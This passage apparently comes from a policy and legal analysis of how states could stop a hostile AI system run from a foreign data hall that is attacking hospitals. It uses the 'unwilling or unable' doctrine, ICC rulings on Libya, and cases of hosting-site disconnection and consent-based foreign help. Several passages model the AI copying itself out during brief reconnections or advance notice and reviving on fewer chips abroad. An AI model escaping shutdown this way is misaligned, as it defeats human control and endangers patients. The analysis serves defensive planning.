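3. ask the host to deal with the threat, and give it time to respond
4. reasonably assess the host's control of the area and its capacity
5. assess the means by which the host proposes to act
6. consider its earlier dealings with the host.

Control is easiest to judge when both governments agree on the facts. In 1996 Turkey defended its operations against Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq by saying that Iraq had no authority there, and Iraq accepted that it had none. In 2002 Russia doubted that Georgia could restore order in the Pankisi Gorge, near Chechnya. Georgia disagreed, and the United States had just begun training Georgian troops, so some observers suspected that Russia was looking for a pretext.

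The same record can also support opposite conclusions. Ecuador said it destroyed 47 camps belonging to the FARC, a Colombian rebel group, in 2007. On 1 March 2008, Colombia bombed another camp in Ecuador without asking Ecuador first. Destroying 47 camps suggests that the government was willing to act, but the bombed camp had stood for two or three months, which suggests that Ecuador could not keep up.

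*The Geography of Cyber Conflict* (Deeks, 2013) applies the test to cyber operations serious enough to count as armed attacks. Its version has five factors and no separate one for the nature of the threat. That factor seems worth keeping for AI, because any government would struggle to shut down a system that had copied itself to ten sites.

Asking the host to stop an attack before intervening helps because the host knows its own networks and companies. But a state that hacks a foreign server can deny it more easily than a state that drops a bomb, so it has less incentive to ask. The host will also want to know how the victim state traced the attack, and the victim will want to know how the host plans to stop it. Both answers may reveal secret technical capabilities, so an honest government may seem evasive. Deeks expects the existing relationship between the two governments to strongly affect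 the outcome.

Deeks would let the victim state skip the request if the host is colluding with the attacker or would tip the attacker off, because an attacker can easily move to another country's servers. A tenant who was tipped off could likewise copy a 500-gigabyte model out of the data hall in under seven minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. But Deeks warns against a broad exception, which would let states ignore the host whenever they distrusted it. A victim state could reduce the risk of copying by asking the host to cut the hall's network first and sending the detailed evidence afterwards.

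In cyber conflict, the host's technical skill matters more than its control of remote districts, and outsiders usually know little about that skill. Both matter for a data hall, which is a building as well as a set of computers. The host's plan can be tested quickly, however. An operation against a rebel camp may take weeks, whereas the effect of disconnecting a server is visible almost at once. Deeks therefore favours letting the host try its own plan first, unless the attack is too severe for trial and error. If the host says carriers will disconnect the hall at noon, the hospitals should know within minutes whether the break-ins have stopped.

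The host's plan may be cruder than the victim's. Deeks would probably still defer to a host that wanted to switch off a server, even if the victim would rather keep it running to gather intelligence. If the host's plan would damage other systems and the victim's would not, the victim could argue that the host is unable to act responsibly. But states can overestimate their own precision. When the US military dismantled a Saudi website in 2008, it accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers, some of them in Germany and Texas.

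For a data center, the evidence on each factor might look like this:

| Factor | Suggests inability | Suggests pretence |
|---|---|---|
| Consent or cooperation | The government quickly agrees to technical help and names an official to work with | It insists on acting alone but sets no date |
| Nature of the threat | Copies run at several sites, and engineers in richer countries have struggled with similar systems | The system runs on a few racks at a known address |
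| Request and time to respond | Officials opened the warning late, then called the landlord the same day | Officials had the address for a week and called nobody |
| Control and capacity | An armed group holds the road, or no one on the staff can identify the racks | Police or tax inspectors entered the same building last month |
| Proposed means | The plan names the building, the carriers and the missing skill | The plan is to form a committee |
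| Earlier dealings | The government is slow with every request | It is quick when its own opponents are the target |

None of this is conclusive. A frightened official may form a committee because no one has told him what else to do.

### How the International Criminal Court decided about Libya

The International Criminal Court (ICC) has had to decide, in criminal cases, whether a state was unable or unwilling to act. It leaves a case to a state that is already dealing with it, unless that state is unwilling or unable to do so genuinely. Article 17 of the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, defines unwillingness and inability separately.

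A state is unwilling if it holds proceedings to shield the suspect, if it delays without justification, or if its proceedings are not independent or impartial. Delay or bias counts only if it is inconsistent with an intent to bring the suspect to justice. A state is unable if, because of the "total or substantial collapse or unavailability" of its judicial system, it cannot obtain the suspect or the necessary evidence, or otherwise carry out the proceedings. Judges therefore have to infer a state's purpose to find it unwilling, but they can find it unable based on what it has failed to obtain.

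In 2013 the ICC applied Article 17 to two Libyans whom Libya wanted to try itself. Saif al-Islam Gaddafi was a son of Muammar Gaddafi, the ruler whom rebels had overthrown in 2011, and Abdullah al-Senussi had been the regime's intelligence chief.

On 31 May 2013 the International Criminal Court found Libya unable to try Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, whom a militia in the town of Zintan had held since November 2011. The judges had "no doubt" that the government was doing all it could to get custody of him, but they saw no concrete progress after 18 months. Libyan law did not allow a trial in his absence while the authorities knew where in Libya he was. Prosecutors had also been unable to interview two witnesses detained in places the government did not control. Libya had not shown that it could protect witnesses, and it had failed to find Gaddafi a lawyer. Because the judges found Libya unable to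 try him, they did not decide whether it was also unwilling.

On 11 October the ICC left al-Senussi's trial to Libya. The country still had militias, attacks on judges and no proven witness protection, but the evidence in this case was different:

- Al-Senussi was in a Tripoli prison that the government controlled. Human Rights Watch had visited him there in April with the justice minister's help.
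- Prosecutors had gathered considerable evidence, including witness statements, written orders, medical records and flight documents.
- The case was moving. It had reached the stage before trial, and a hearing on 19 September had passed without incident.
- He had no lawyer either, which the judges thought could become a fatal obstacle, but several local lawyers had said they were willing to represent him.

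The judges also treated Libya's use of international assistance as relevant. They found no sign that Libya was shielding al-Senussi, and they blamed his lack of a lawyer mainly on the security situation.

The ICC asked whether Libya could try a particular man, and did not treat disorder elsewhere as proof that it couldn't. The victim state should likewise ask who controls the data hall, what officials have obtained since the warning, and whether work on the shutdown is progressing.

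The comparison with Libya has an important weakness, because Libya wanted to keep the cases and so was trying to prove that it was able. A government that pretends to be unable has the opposite motive, so the Libya rulings show how judges detect exaggerated ability but offer little guidance on detecting faked inability.

The finding on Gaddafi also carries less authority than it seems to. The ICC's appeals judges upheld the result in May 2014 because Libya had not shown that it was investigating the same case. Only Judge Sang-Hyun Song, in a separate opinion, relied on Libya's failure to get custody of Gaddafi. The appeals judges confirmed the al-Senussi ruling unanimously, according to the ICC's *Al-Senussi case* (2014). The Coalition for the ICC's *Al-Senussi admissibility ruling sparks mixed reaction from civil society* reports that some campaigners still doubted that Libya could try him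 fairly.

The first rulings came 13 months after Libya's challenge in the Gaddafi case and six months after its challenge in al-Senussi's, which would be far too slow for the hospitals. Gaddafi never appeared in The Hague, even after the finding of inability. A Tripoli court convicted him in July 2015 while the militia still held him, and his lawyers said that he was released in April 2016, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *ICC Pre-Trial Chamber I rejects Saif Al-Islam Gaddafi’s admissibility challenge*. An assassin killed him in February 2026 (Asharq Al-Awsat's *15 Years After Gaddafi's Death, Supporters Struggle to Find Political ‘Heir’* (2026)). The ICC first confirmed charges against a Libyan suspect in July 2026, after 15 years of investigation (Human Rights Watch's *Libya* (2026)).

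### The offer of help as a test

A victim state cannot wait for a court to rule, but it can offer to send engineers and see whether the host accepts. A government that wants the system stopped but lacks engineers has a lot to gain from accepting. If a government is only pretending, the visiting engineers may discover that it could have acted all along. Governments that are really unable should therefore accept more often.

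Suppose 200 governments say they cannot shut down AI systems on their territory, and 100 of them are telling the truth while the other 100 are pretending. If 80% of the unable governments and 30% of the pretending ones accept help, then 80 unable and 30 pretending governments accept. Accepting help therefore raises the probability that a government is really unable from 50% to about 73% (80 out of 110). Of the 90 governments that refuse, 20 are unable, so refusing lowers the probability to about 22%.

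These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often either kind of government accepts help. In this example, acceptance is only modest evidence of real inability, and there is still more than a one in four chance that the government is pretending. The result also depends on the starting probability. If earlier evidence had put the probability of real inability at only 20%, acceptance would raise it to 40%, and pretence would still be more likely.

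### When the offer misleads

A government that cannot cope may still refuse help because it fears for its sovereignty. Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar on 2 May 2008 and left about 138,000 people dead or missing. The military government plainly could not cope. It accepted some supplies but kept most foreign aid workers out, while American, British and French warships waited off the coast. France's foreign minister suggested delivering aid without the government's consent, which must have added to the generals' fears. The generals were also busy with a constitutional referendum, which they held in most of the country on 10 May.

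On 23 May, three weeks after the storm, Myanmar's leader, Than Shwe, told the UN secretary-general that aid workers could come in. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to which Myanmar belongs, helped to coordinate the aid. The generals could not help the survivors themselves, and for those three weeks they were largely unwilling to let others do it. An observer who used the offer of help as a test would have wrongly taken the early refusals as evidence that Myanmar could manage alone.

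How strongly a refusal suggests pretence therefore depends on who offers help and what the offer involves. Suppose a rival power offers to send police into the data hall, and only 40% of governments that are really unable to act and 10% of those pretending accept. Acceptance would now raise the probability of real inability from 50% to 80%, but refusal would lower it only to 40%. A video call with an engineer from a friendly neighbour would be a better first offer. A standing procedure for requesting help, such as the one for nuclear emergencies, might also make accepting less humiliating.

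A government that is only pretending to be unable to shut down the systems may accept help and then obstruct it. Iraq agreed to UN weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, but that June its guards fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium. A government hosting the data hall could obstruct more subtly by delaying visas for the engineers, taking them to the wrong building, or giving the tenant a night to wipe the servers.

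Governments pretending to be unable would also learn to accept the offer once they knew that others treated it as a test. If 60% of them accepted, acceptance would raise the probability of real inability only from 50% to 57%.

### Site access, logs and past conduct

If a government accepts the offer of help, the victim state can then make requests that a pretending government would find harder to meet. Suppose that 70% of the unable governments that accepted help also give the engineers prompt access to the site, but only 20% of the pretending ones do. Then 56 unable and 6 pretending governments grant access, so access raises the probability of real inability to about 90%. Of the governments that accepted help but withheld access, 24 are unable and 24 are pretending, so the probability is back to 50%, where it was before the offer.

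| Response | Unable governments, out of 100 | Pretending governments, out of 100 | Probability of real inability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a modest offer | 80 | 30 | 73% |
| Refuses a modest offer | 20 | 70 | 22% |
| Accepts it and gives prompt access | 56 | 6 | 90% |
| Accepts it but withholds access | 24 | 24 | 50% |
| Accepts an intrusive offer | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Refuses an intrusive offer | 60 | 90 | 40% |

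Site access is a fair test of a government's claim of inability only if the government controls the site. Moldova could not let anyone into a data hall in Transnistria, but it could still hand over its old records and let others act. If it refused, inability would be hard to accept as the reason. Visits can also be dangerous. When ICC staff went to see Saif al-Islam Gaddafi in Zintan in June 2012, the militia held four of them for almost four weeks.

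A government can share logs more easily than it can give access to a building. The carriers have traffic records, the server company has account records, and the landlord may know who has used an entry card. A government that is pretending could edit these records, but the victims have some of the same information. If a hospital recorded a connection from the hall at 02:14 and the carrier's log doesn't show it, the log is incomplete or someone has altered it. If the government says it has switched off all 300 chips, electricity readings should show that the hall's load fell by 300 to 600 kilowatts. An honest government may still be slow to share logs because they contain other customers' data.

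Past conduct is the hardest of these signals to fake, because it has already happened. What a government has managed when it cared about the result is particularly useful evidence. Uganda's regulator had the whole country's internet cut off on the eve of the January 2021 election. A government that has done this cannot convincingly claim it has no way to reach its carriers, although isolating one data hall takes more precision than disconnecting a country. Deeks cautions that an old record means less after a change of regime or an improvement in the state's forces.

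### The accusing state as judge

The state that wants to act also decides whether the host is telling the truth. Strasberg and Gherezghiher note that, before Deeks proposed common factors, each state was in effect interpreting the "unwilling or unable" test for itself. Common factors help other governments spot a bad argument, but the accusing state still chooses how to read the evidence. It can treat a slow reply as unwillingness or a quick one as a trick. Deeks drew the factors mostly from the explanations of states that had used force, and accepted that this would bias them towards such states. Critics add that those states have mostly been powerful and the hosts mostly weak.

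The objection is serious, and the obvious remedy, an independent court, took at least six months in the Libyan cases. Incident response teams from two or three uninvolved countries could probably compare the request, the reply and the logs within a day, but no such standing panel exists. Without one, the victim state could write down, before making its offer, which responses it would treat as evidence of inability, and give a copy to a third government. This would make it harder for the state to change its mind about what a refusal meant.

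The ICC judges expected Libya to support its claims with evidence, but did not make it disprove every doubt the defence raised. A host that pleads inability should likewise have to show what it has tried, but not answer every suspicion about its motives.

With hospitals under attack, the victim state may have to act before it is sure whether the host's inability is real. It could offer an engineer while preparing to apply pressure, and give the host a few hours to take one small step that almost any government could manage, such as calling the landlord of the building where the systems run.

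## Cutting off a hosting site from outside the country

The system in the data hall can reach foreign hospitals only through the hall's internet connection, and part of that connection usually lies outside the host state. If the companies that run that part stop carrying the hall's traffic, the break-ins stop without anyone entering the country or hacking a server. The method works whether the host government is unable to act or only pretending to be, so the victims can use it before they know which is true.

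### How a hosting site reaches the internet

A hosting firm needs a block of internet addresses, often 256, for its servers and a number that identifies its network to other networks. The firm's routers announce those addresses to neighbouring networks, which add their own numbers and pass the announcement on. Within minutes, networks all over the world have a path to the servers.

A small firm can't run cables to everyone, so it pays one or more upstream providers, larger networks that carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. An upstream provider can end the service by closing the connection between its routers and the firm's. Other networks then delete that path. The servers keep running, but nothing gets in or out unless the firm has another upstream provider. In that case, its traffic shifts there almost immediately, so all the providers have to act at about the same time.

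In Malaysia or Kenya, the hall's upstream provider might be a local company that buys its own service from international carriers. If the local company does nothing, those carriers can refuse traffic for the hall's block of addresses, but this would also cut off any other customers who share the block with the tenant. The carriers could also drop the local company, but that might disconnect much of the country. They can block single addresses instead, though the tenant may be able to change its address faster than the carriers can update their filters.

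Disconnecting a hosting site from abroad is much easier to justify legally than entering it. A carrier that drops a customer for breaking its contract is not acting for any state, and a government that orders its own carriers to cut the connection is regulating companies on its own territory. Article 35 of the ITU's constitution also lets a member state suspend international telecommunication services if it immediately notifies the other members.

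### McColo

Bulletproof hosting firms rent out servers and ignore abuse complaints and police requests. McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, was a notorious example. Its customers included the operators of several large botnets, which are networks of hacked computers controlled through a central server. The servers at McColo sent little spam directly, but they sent instructions for spamming to hundreds of thousands of infected PCs around the world.

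Anti-spam groups had warned about McColo for several years, according to Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust*. American authorities had also investigated. In *How Can So Much Spam Come From One Place?*, Krebs (2008) quoted a federal official who said privately that it was hard to build a case that would convince a jury.

Brian Krebs, then a reporter at the Washington Post, gathered evidence from several security researchers. On Monday, 10 November 2008, the Post took it to McColo's two upstream providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. Hurricane Electric looked into it and cut all its connections to McColo "within the hour", its director Benny Ng said in Dark Reading's *Hosting King Of Spam And Botnets Shut Down, For Now*. McColo went offline at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday, according to Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008).

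Ng told Krebs that before the Post's report there had been "no compelling overall picture". Blacklists of spam senders had not flagged the control servers, and Ng said privacy law barred the company from reading its customers' traffic. Security specialist John Bambenek doubted that either carrier had been unaware of the problem. After years of not acting on scattered complaints, both carriers acted within about a day of receiving a single well-organised file.

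Spam fell immediately, but estimates of the fall ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus measured about 60%, Krebs reported at least 65%, and the security firm IronPort saw more than 40%. Spamhaus thought the lowest figures came from places that counted spam only after their filters had removed most of it. Those filters had already been stopping botnet spam, so their users gained less from the shutdown.

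*How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009), the most careful study of the shutdown's effect, used seven weeks of data from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Legitimate mail stayed fairly steady, at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays, while spam dropped sharply. For some customers, the provider rejected mail to nonexistent addresses. This check caught as many as 900,000 messages in a day before the shutdown, but only about 50,000 afterwards. The number caught by blacklists also fell proportionately more than total spam. Hospitals checking whether a disconnection had worked should therefore count every attempted break-in, including those their defences blocked.

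McColo got back online on Saturday, 15 November. A reseller connected it to the European carrier Telia, which had equipment in San Jose. Spamhaus assumed the reseller had not heard the news. Telia cancelled the connection after complaints. Spamhaus says the connection lasted no more than a few hours, while Slashdot's *McColo Briefly Returns, Hands Off Botnet Control* puts it at about 12. In that time McColo sent up to 15 megabytes of data a second to servers in Russia. The security company FireEye estimated that the operators of one botnet, Rustock, might have regained 10,000 to 15,000 of their roughly 100,000 infected PCs by telling them to report to a new server in Russia.

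Another botnet, Srizbi, was back under criminal control on 25 November, two weeks after the shutdown, with new control servers in Estonia. Its infected PCs had been looking for instructions at fallback web addresses. Keizer (2008), in *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming*, reported that a security firm had kept the criminals out by registering those addresses first, but then stopped. Srizbi never regained its old strength. Mori, Esquivel and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet*, found that it sent 30–45% of the spam reaching a company in Tokyo in spring and summer 2008, but only 2–8% in early 2009.

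Other botnets took over some of the spamming. Mori and colleagues found that spam at a site on a research network had almost returned to its old level by April 2009, while the Tokyo company was still receiving about half its peak volume six months after the shutdown. Disconnecting McColo therefore reduced spam for between a few months and half a year, depending on the recipient.

McColo's servers stayed in their building in downtown San Jose, which American police could have entered at any time with a warrant. The case is good evidence of how disconnection works, but it provides little evidence about weak host states.

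### Stark Industries and the Dutch seizure

Stark Industries, a hosting company registered in Britain, appeared two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. It soon became a major source of attacks that flooded European websites with traffic. Two Moldovan brothers, Ivan and Iurie Neculiti, ran it through their Moldovan company, PQ Hosting.

The European Union sanctioned Stark and the brothers on 20 May 2025 for enabling Russian state-backed cyberattacks and disinformation. KrebsOnSecurity, which Krebs now runs, reports that the EU also sanctioned PQ Hosting. But *One Step Ahead* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, reproduces the entries and found that the EU had mentioned PQ Hosting several times without listing it. Recorded Future thinks this omission may have been a critical gap.

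The owners had time to prepare. In April, most of Stark's Russian addresses moved to UFO Hosting, a new Moscow company. On 8 May, 12 days before the sanctions, Radio Free Europe's Moldovan service reported on a leaked list that named the brothers. Five days later, someone registered a new Moldovan entity, PQ Hosting Plus, which took over Stark's network number. On 29 May, PQ Hosting announced that it had become THE.Hosting, under WorkTitans, a Dutch company that presented itself as a recruitment firm. WorkTitans got its own network number in June. Recorded Future judged the sanctions largely ineffective, with "no significant or lasting disruption".

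The sanctions also did not cover MIRhosting, a Dutch company that had been one of Stark's two main connections to the internet. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that WorkTitans later relied on MIRhosting for all its connectivity. If so, one company in an EU country could have cut WorkTitans off from the internet. WorkTitans' registry entry listed ten networks as connections, among them Hurricane Electric and Telia's former carrier business, but such an entry may describe connections a firm only plans to use.

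On 18 May 2026, almost a year after the sanctions, Dutch financial investigators searched two data centers and three business premises and seized more than 800 servers. They arrested two men on suspicion of breaking the sanctions, including the director of MIRhosting. The company denied the allegations, saying that it had supplied only space, power and connectivity and that it was suspending service to WorkTitans, according to The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations* (2026).

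Sanctions made it illegal to deal with certain named entities, but the owners could change the names without moving any servers. The Dutch investigators seized the servers, and THE.Hosting told customers that it could not recover the data on them. Anyone who had been running an attack from those servers had to rebuild it elsewhere, and the investigators now had records that might identify the customers.

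But the network survived. ELLIO, a security company that runs decoy computers to attract attackers, saw about 20 of the network's addresses scanning for weaknesses on the day of the raid, 28 the next day and 32 the day after that. ELLIO's *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning* reports that WorkTitans' main network was still announcing 484 blocks of addresses on 26 May, though about a third of the ranges it had recently used for scanning had disappeared from the internet. The network may have survived MIRhosting's suspension because WorkTitans had found another upstream provider. Some of its servers may also have been abroad, since the registry assigned many of its address blocks to Latvia, Portugal, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, but the addresses used in Transnistria showed that a registry entry does not prove where a machine is.

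Check Point, another security company, judges the raid more favourably in *The Server Seizure That Affects Also Iran's Cyber Operations*, arguing that it disrupted several separate hacking operations at once. Both accounts may be right, because customers with servers in the Dutch racks lost them while the others kept operating. A seizure like this also needs investigators who can enter the building, so a host state that is unable to act cannot carry one out.

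### Hosts in Russia, and the risk to other customers

Media Land, a bulletproof host in Russia, is a closer parallel to a data hall that outsiders cannot enter, although Russia is probably unwilling rather than unable to close it. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned it on 19 November 2025. Zach Edwards of the security firm Silent Push said in CyberScoop's *Five Eyes just made life harder for bulletproof hosting providers* that it would stay online until its network partners cut it off. Its two partners were a Russian network and a British one, RETN Limited. Britain could in principle have put pressure on RETN, but the Russian connection would have remained, so other carriers would have had to refuse Media Land's addresses to cut it off.

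In April 2026, a Moscow court put Media Land's director, Alexander Volosovik, under house arrest in a fraud case. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) tracked 2,240 customers' web domains on a service he ran that constantly moved them between rented servers. In June, two months after the house arrest began, 1,439 of the domains were still active, and about 80% of those still used servers that Intel 471 had already linked to him. Intel 471 concludes that lasting results depend on also disrupting the upstream providers, domain registration and payments.

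On the day of the Media Land sanctions, nine agencies from six countries, led by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Bulletproof Defense* (2025). They warn that bulletproof hosts often rent space from ordinary providers and spread their servers over many networks. Blocking a network number may therefore cut off innocent customers, and it may fail to stop the guilty ones because a host can get a new number in two to five business days and move its addresses there.

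The agencies recommend deciding case by case whether to block a network, a range of addresses or a single address. They say providers should record the reason for each block and give customers a quick way to challenge it. They also suggest blocking a network's malicious ranges for a set time, such as 90 days, and then asking its managers for proof that they have removed the abusers. These procedures would suit the data hall if it also housed a bank's records, but carriers would have to complete them within hours.

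### The scam compounds on Myanmar's border

Thousands of people, many of them trafficked, defraud strangers online from compounds around Myawaddy, a Myanmar town on the Thai border. Local militias control the land, and Myanmar's military government has had little authority there. Some of the militias have ties to the army, so the government was probably also partly unwilling to act.

The compounds bought their electricity from Thailand. In June 2023, at the Myanmar government's request, Thailand stopped supplying one of the main sites, Shwe Kokko, which switched to generators. On 5 February 2025, after the abduction of a Chinese actor had brought pressure from China, Thailand cut electricity, fuel and internet supplies to five border areas, a day after its National Security Council decided to act. The areas had been using about 20 megawatts of electricity in total.

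Ordinary residents lost power too, while many compounds kept working on diesel generators. In the following weeks, the militias released about 7,000 people. Thailand and China were also pressing the militias directly, so how much the power cut contributed is unclear. By autumn, satellite images showed new construction at KK Park, one of the largest compounds.

The operators replaced the Thai internet lines with Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, which had no licence in Myanmar. Starlink had a negligible share of the country's internet use at the beginning of 2025, but it was the largest provider from July to the start of October, according to estimates by APNIC, the regional address registry. Many of its users were not involved in scams, so the ranking overstates how much the compounds relied on it.

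On 22 October 2025, SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam centers. Myanmar's army had raided KK Park a few days earlier, and more than 1,500 people fled to Thailand around that time. The raid and the shutoff came too close together for anyone to separate their effects. The numbers of terminals and people also don't measure how much fraud was committed from the compounds before and after.

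Neither Thailand nor SpaceX had to enter Myanmar. The Thai measures affected whole towns, but SpaceX could switch off individual dishes. A foreign government trying to isolate a remote data hall should therefore contact satellite companies at the same time as the carriers that use cables.

### How long disconnection took

| Action | Counted from | Time to effect |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream providers disconnect McColo | The Post's evidence reaching them | About a day |
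| Telia disconnects McColo again | McColo's return | A few hours to about 12 hours |
| Dutch investigators seize WorkTitans' servers | EU sanctions on Stark | 363 days |
| Thailand cuts power to the border areas | National Security Council decision | One day |
| SpaceX disables terminals near the compounds | A Californian prosecutor's warning to Starlink in July 2024 | About 15 months |

The times are only roughly comparable because they are counted from different starting points. Cutting off McColo, for example, took years if counted from Spamhaus' first warnings. Still, none of the technical steps seems to have taken more than a few hours, and most of the delay came before someone decided to act.

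Cutting off the data hall within a day seems achievable if the victims already know which carriers serve it and can send them all the same clear evidence. It could take much longer if one carrier refused and its home government had to find a legal power to compel it.

### What carries over to an AI system

Disconnecting the data hall would end the break-ins within minutes, but the model would keep running. It could go on analysing files it had already stolen or writing new attack software, and resume its attacks if anyone restored the connection. Hospitals would still have to find and remove the programs the model had planted on their computers. Infected PCs similarly kept checking for instructions after McColo went down.

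A brief reconnection like McColo's would be far more dangerous if the site hosted an AI system. At 15 megabytes a second, a 500-gigabyte model would take a little over nine hours to copy, so 12 hours online could be enough to move it to another country. The carriers would therefore have to warn other carriers and resellers before the tenant found a new connection. A single satellite dish uploading 20 megabits per second would need more than two days to copy the model, but it could still carry commands to a hospital's computers, which take very little bandwidth.

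Disconnecting a site does not stop a copy that is already running elsewhere. Advance notice is therefore more harmful than it was with Stark, whose owners needed weeks to rearrange their companies. Twelve days' notice would give a tenant that can copy the model in minutes plenty of time to rent chips abroad and test the new site.

The shortage of AI chips would probably do more to limit the scale of an AI system revived elsewhere than to prevent its revival. Moving may be harder for an AI system than for a spammer, because almost any cheap computer can serve as a botnet's control server, while few companies could immediately rent out a replacement for the hall's 300 chips. But the tenant may not need that many, because a 500-gigabyte model would fit on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, which is much easier to find. That server would have less than 3% of the hall's computing power,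 so the system could attack far fewer targets at once.

In some of the places where the host state is weakest, a site may be easier to cut off from abroad because it has few routes to the outside world. Crimea's traffic came to depend on two Russian carriers, and a damaged submarine cable took out most of Yemen's internet capacity. The companies that control these routes may be hostile, however. A data hall in Johor could have many more carriers available, so more of them would have to cooperate, but Malaysia's government can send someone to the building.

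Disconnection also locks out people who might have stopped the system remotely. If the server company is abroad and willing to help, its engineers cannot log in to suspend the tenant's account once the carriers have cut the line. The victims should therefore call the server company first, if it answers quickly and is unlikely to warn the tenant.

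## Foreign help by invitation and by advance consent

Cutting the data hall's connection does not stop the model, so someone has to log in to the servers or enter the building to shut it down. If the host state has no engineers who can do this, foreign engineers may have to. If the host consents, they do not have to plead necessity or show that the host committed a wrong to justify acting on its territory. A friendly government with weak regulators would probably agree, so the difficulty is getting clear permission from the right official before the tenant moves the model.

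### What makes consent valid

Article 20 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* makes an otherwise wrongful act lawful if the affected state validly consents, but only "to the extent that the act remains within the limits of that consent". According to the Commission's commentary, consent is valid only if it comes from someone with authority over the matter. For example, an official who can admit foreign police to an office building may have no power to admit them to a military base. The state must also consent freely, so permission obtained by threats, fraud or bribery does not count.

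The state must also express its consent. A foreign government cannot assume that the host would have agreed, even if the state has collapsed and there is no one to ask. If the host agrees only afterwards, it gives up its claim, but the visitors still broke the law when they entered. Consent lifts only the obligations owed to the state that gives it. The host's permission would not, for example, release anyone from American export controls on the chips.

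The International Court of Justice considered the limits of consent in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). The Congo had let Ugandan troops operate against rebels near the border between the two countries, and the two governments signed a protocol on border security on 27 April 1998. That August, Ugandan forces began taking towns and airports far from the border. The court found that the Congo's consent had covered only certain places and aims, so it could not have justified this advance even if still in force.

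The court also held that the Congo could withdraw its consent without any particular formalities. A statement by President Laurent-Désiré Kabila, published on 28 July, was ambiguous about whether Ugandan troops had to leave. The judges therefore dated the withdrawal to 8 August at the latest, when the Congo accused Uganda of invasion at a summit. Likewise, a minister who telephoned the foreign engineers in the data hall and told them to stop would probably end their permission at once. If the message was unclear, they should stop and ask what the minister meant.

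Judges can disagree about whether a document gives consent. In July 1999 the warring states signed the Lusaka ceasefire agreement, which included a timetable for foreign armies to leave. *Separate opinion of Judge Parra-Aranguren* concludes that the Congo had consented to the armies' presence until then. The majority thought that it had only agreed on how they would leave. The Congo had sued in June 1999, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005), so the judgment came six and a half years after the case began. A written consent for the data hall should therefore name the building, the tenant, the permitted acts and the hour the permission ends. Permission to suspend one tenant's chips would not cover copying a bank's records from the next rack.

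### Foreign cyber teams in Costa Rica and Ukraine

On 18 April 2022, Costa Rica's finance ministry shut down its tax and customs systems after a ransomware attack by Conti, a criminal group based largely in Russia. The outgoing government refused to pay and sought help abroad. Within about a week, it said it had technical support from the United States, Spain, Israel and Microsoft. Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency when he took office as president on 8 May and said the attacks had affected 27 institutions.

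AdvIntel, a security firm, later traced the break-in to stolen remote-access credentials and dated it to 11 April, a week before the shutdown. The foreign governments' findings and the terms of their access have mostly stayed private, and it is unclear how many of their experts travelled to Costa Rica and how many worked remotely. The main tax system was down for about eight weeks.

Spain donated anti-ransomware software. On 31 May a second group, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals. Chaves said the fund had not started using the Spanish software. A government can accept foreign help within days and still fail to get its own agencies to use it.

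American "hunt forward" teams do more intrusive work. These teams from US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, search an ally's networks for hackers at the ally's request. An advance party reached Ukraine in early December 2021, as Russian troops were massing at the border. It was meant to prepare for a later deployment, but its leader decided to stay because of the danger, and the rest of the team arrived within about a week. The team grew to around 40 people and left shortly before Russia invaded in February 2022.

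Ukraine chose the networks, and the Americans worked beside Ukrainian staff. American experts in the country reportedly found and removed malware that could have erased crucial files on the state railway's computers. The railway carried hundreds of thousands of people to safety in the first days of the war. Similar malware reportedly went unnoticed at the border police and disabled computers at a crossing into Romania. Neither government has published a full list of the networks searched or the date of Ukraine's request. In July 2022, Cyber Command published technical traces of malware found in Ukraine, in coordination with Ukraine's security service.

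In both countries, foreigners were helping a government with its own computers. Here, however, the data hall is private property and the tenant is hostile, so the host government would need a legal power to let anyone touch the servers. The engineers' task would still be narrower, because they would already know the address and would have to stop 300 chips, whereas a hunt forward team may search for weeks without knowing what it is looking for.

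### The removal of Libya's chemical weapons precursors

In 2016 foreign states took chemicals left over from Muammar Gaddafi's weapons program out of Libya at its government's request. Libya had about 500 tonnes of these "category 2" chemicals, mostly ingredients for making chemical weapons. Islamic State fighters had carried out attacks near the storage area. The UN-backed Government of National Accord was based in Tripoli, while a rival administration and its army held much of the east.

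Libya had begun sounding out other countries around the start of the year. On 16 July its authority for chemical weapons wrote to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate, asking for help destroying the chemicals quickly. The authority also reported that Libya had already moved them all to a site in the north. The OPCW's governing council agreed on 20 July to help. On 22 July the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2298 in a 13-minute meeting, according to the United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2298 (2016)* (2016).

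Libya's consent was not enough because the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids members from transferring chemical weapons to anyone. Other states owed that duty to all the members, so Libya could not waive it. Resolution 2298 authorised states to "acquire, control, transport, transfer and destroy" the chemicals, in appropriate consultation with the Government of National Accord. The Council had used a similar method for Syria's chemical weapons in 2013.

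Egypt voted in favour but complained that members had only 72 hours to examine the text. Its representative also saw no clear reason to invoke Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council impose binding measures. Egypt was presumably worried about precedent, since a resolution under Chapter VII does not legally depend on the host's continued agreement.

A Danish-led operation shipped the chemicals out of the port of Misrata on 27 August, and they reached a specialised plant in Munster, Germany, in early September. The OPCW sent the Council regular progress reports, such as the one attached to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 28 December 2016 from the Secretary-General* (2016). The plant finished destroying the chemicals on 23 November 2017.

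| Step | Counted from | Time |
|---|---|---|
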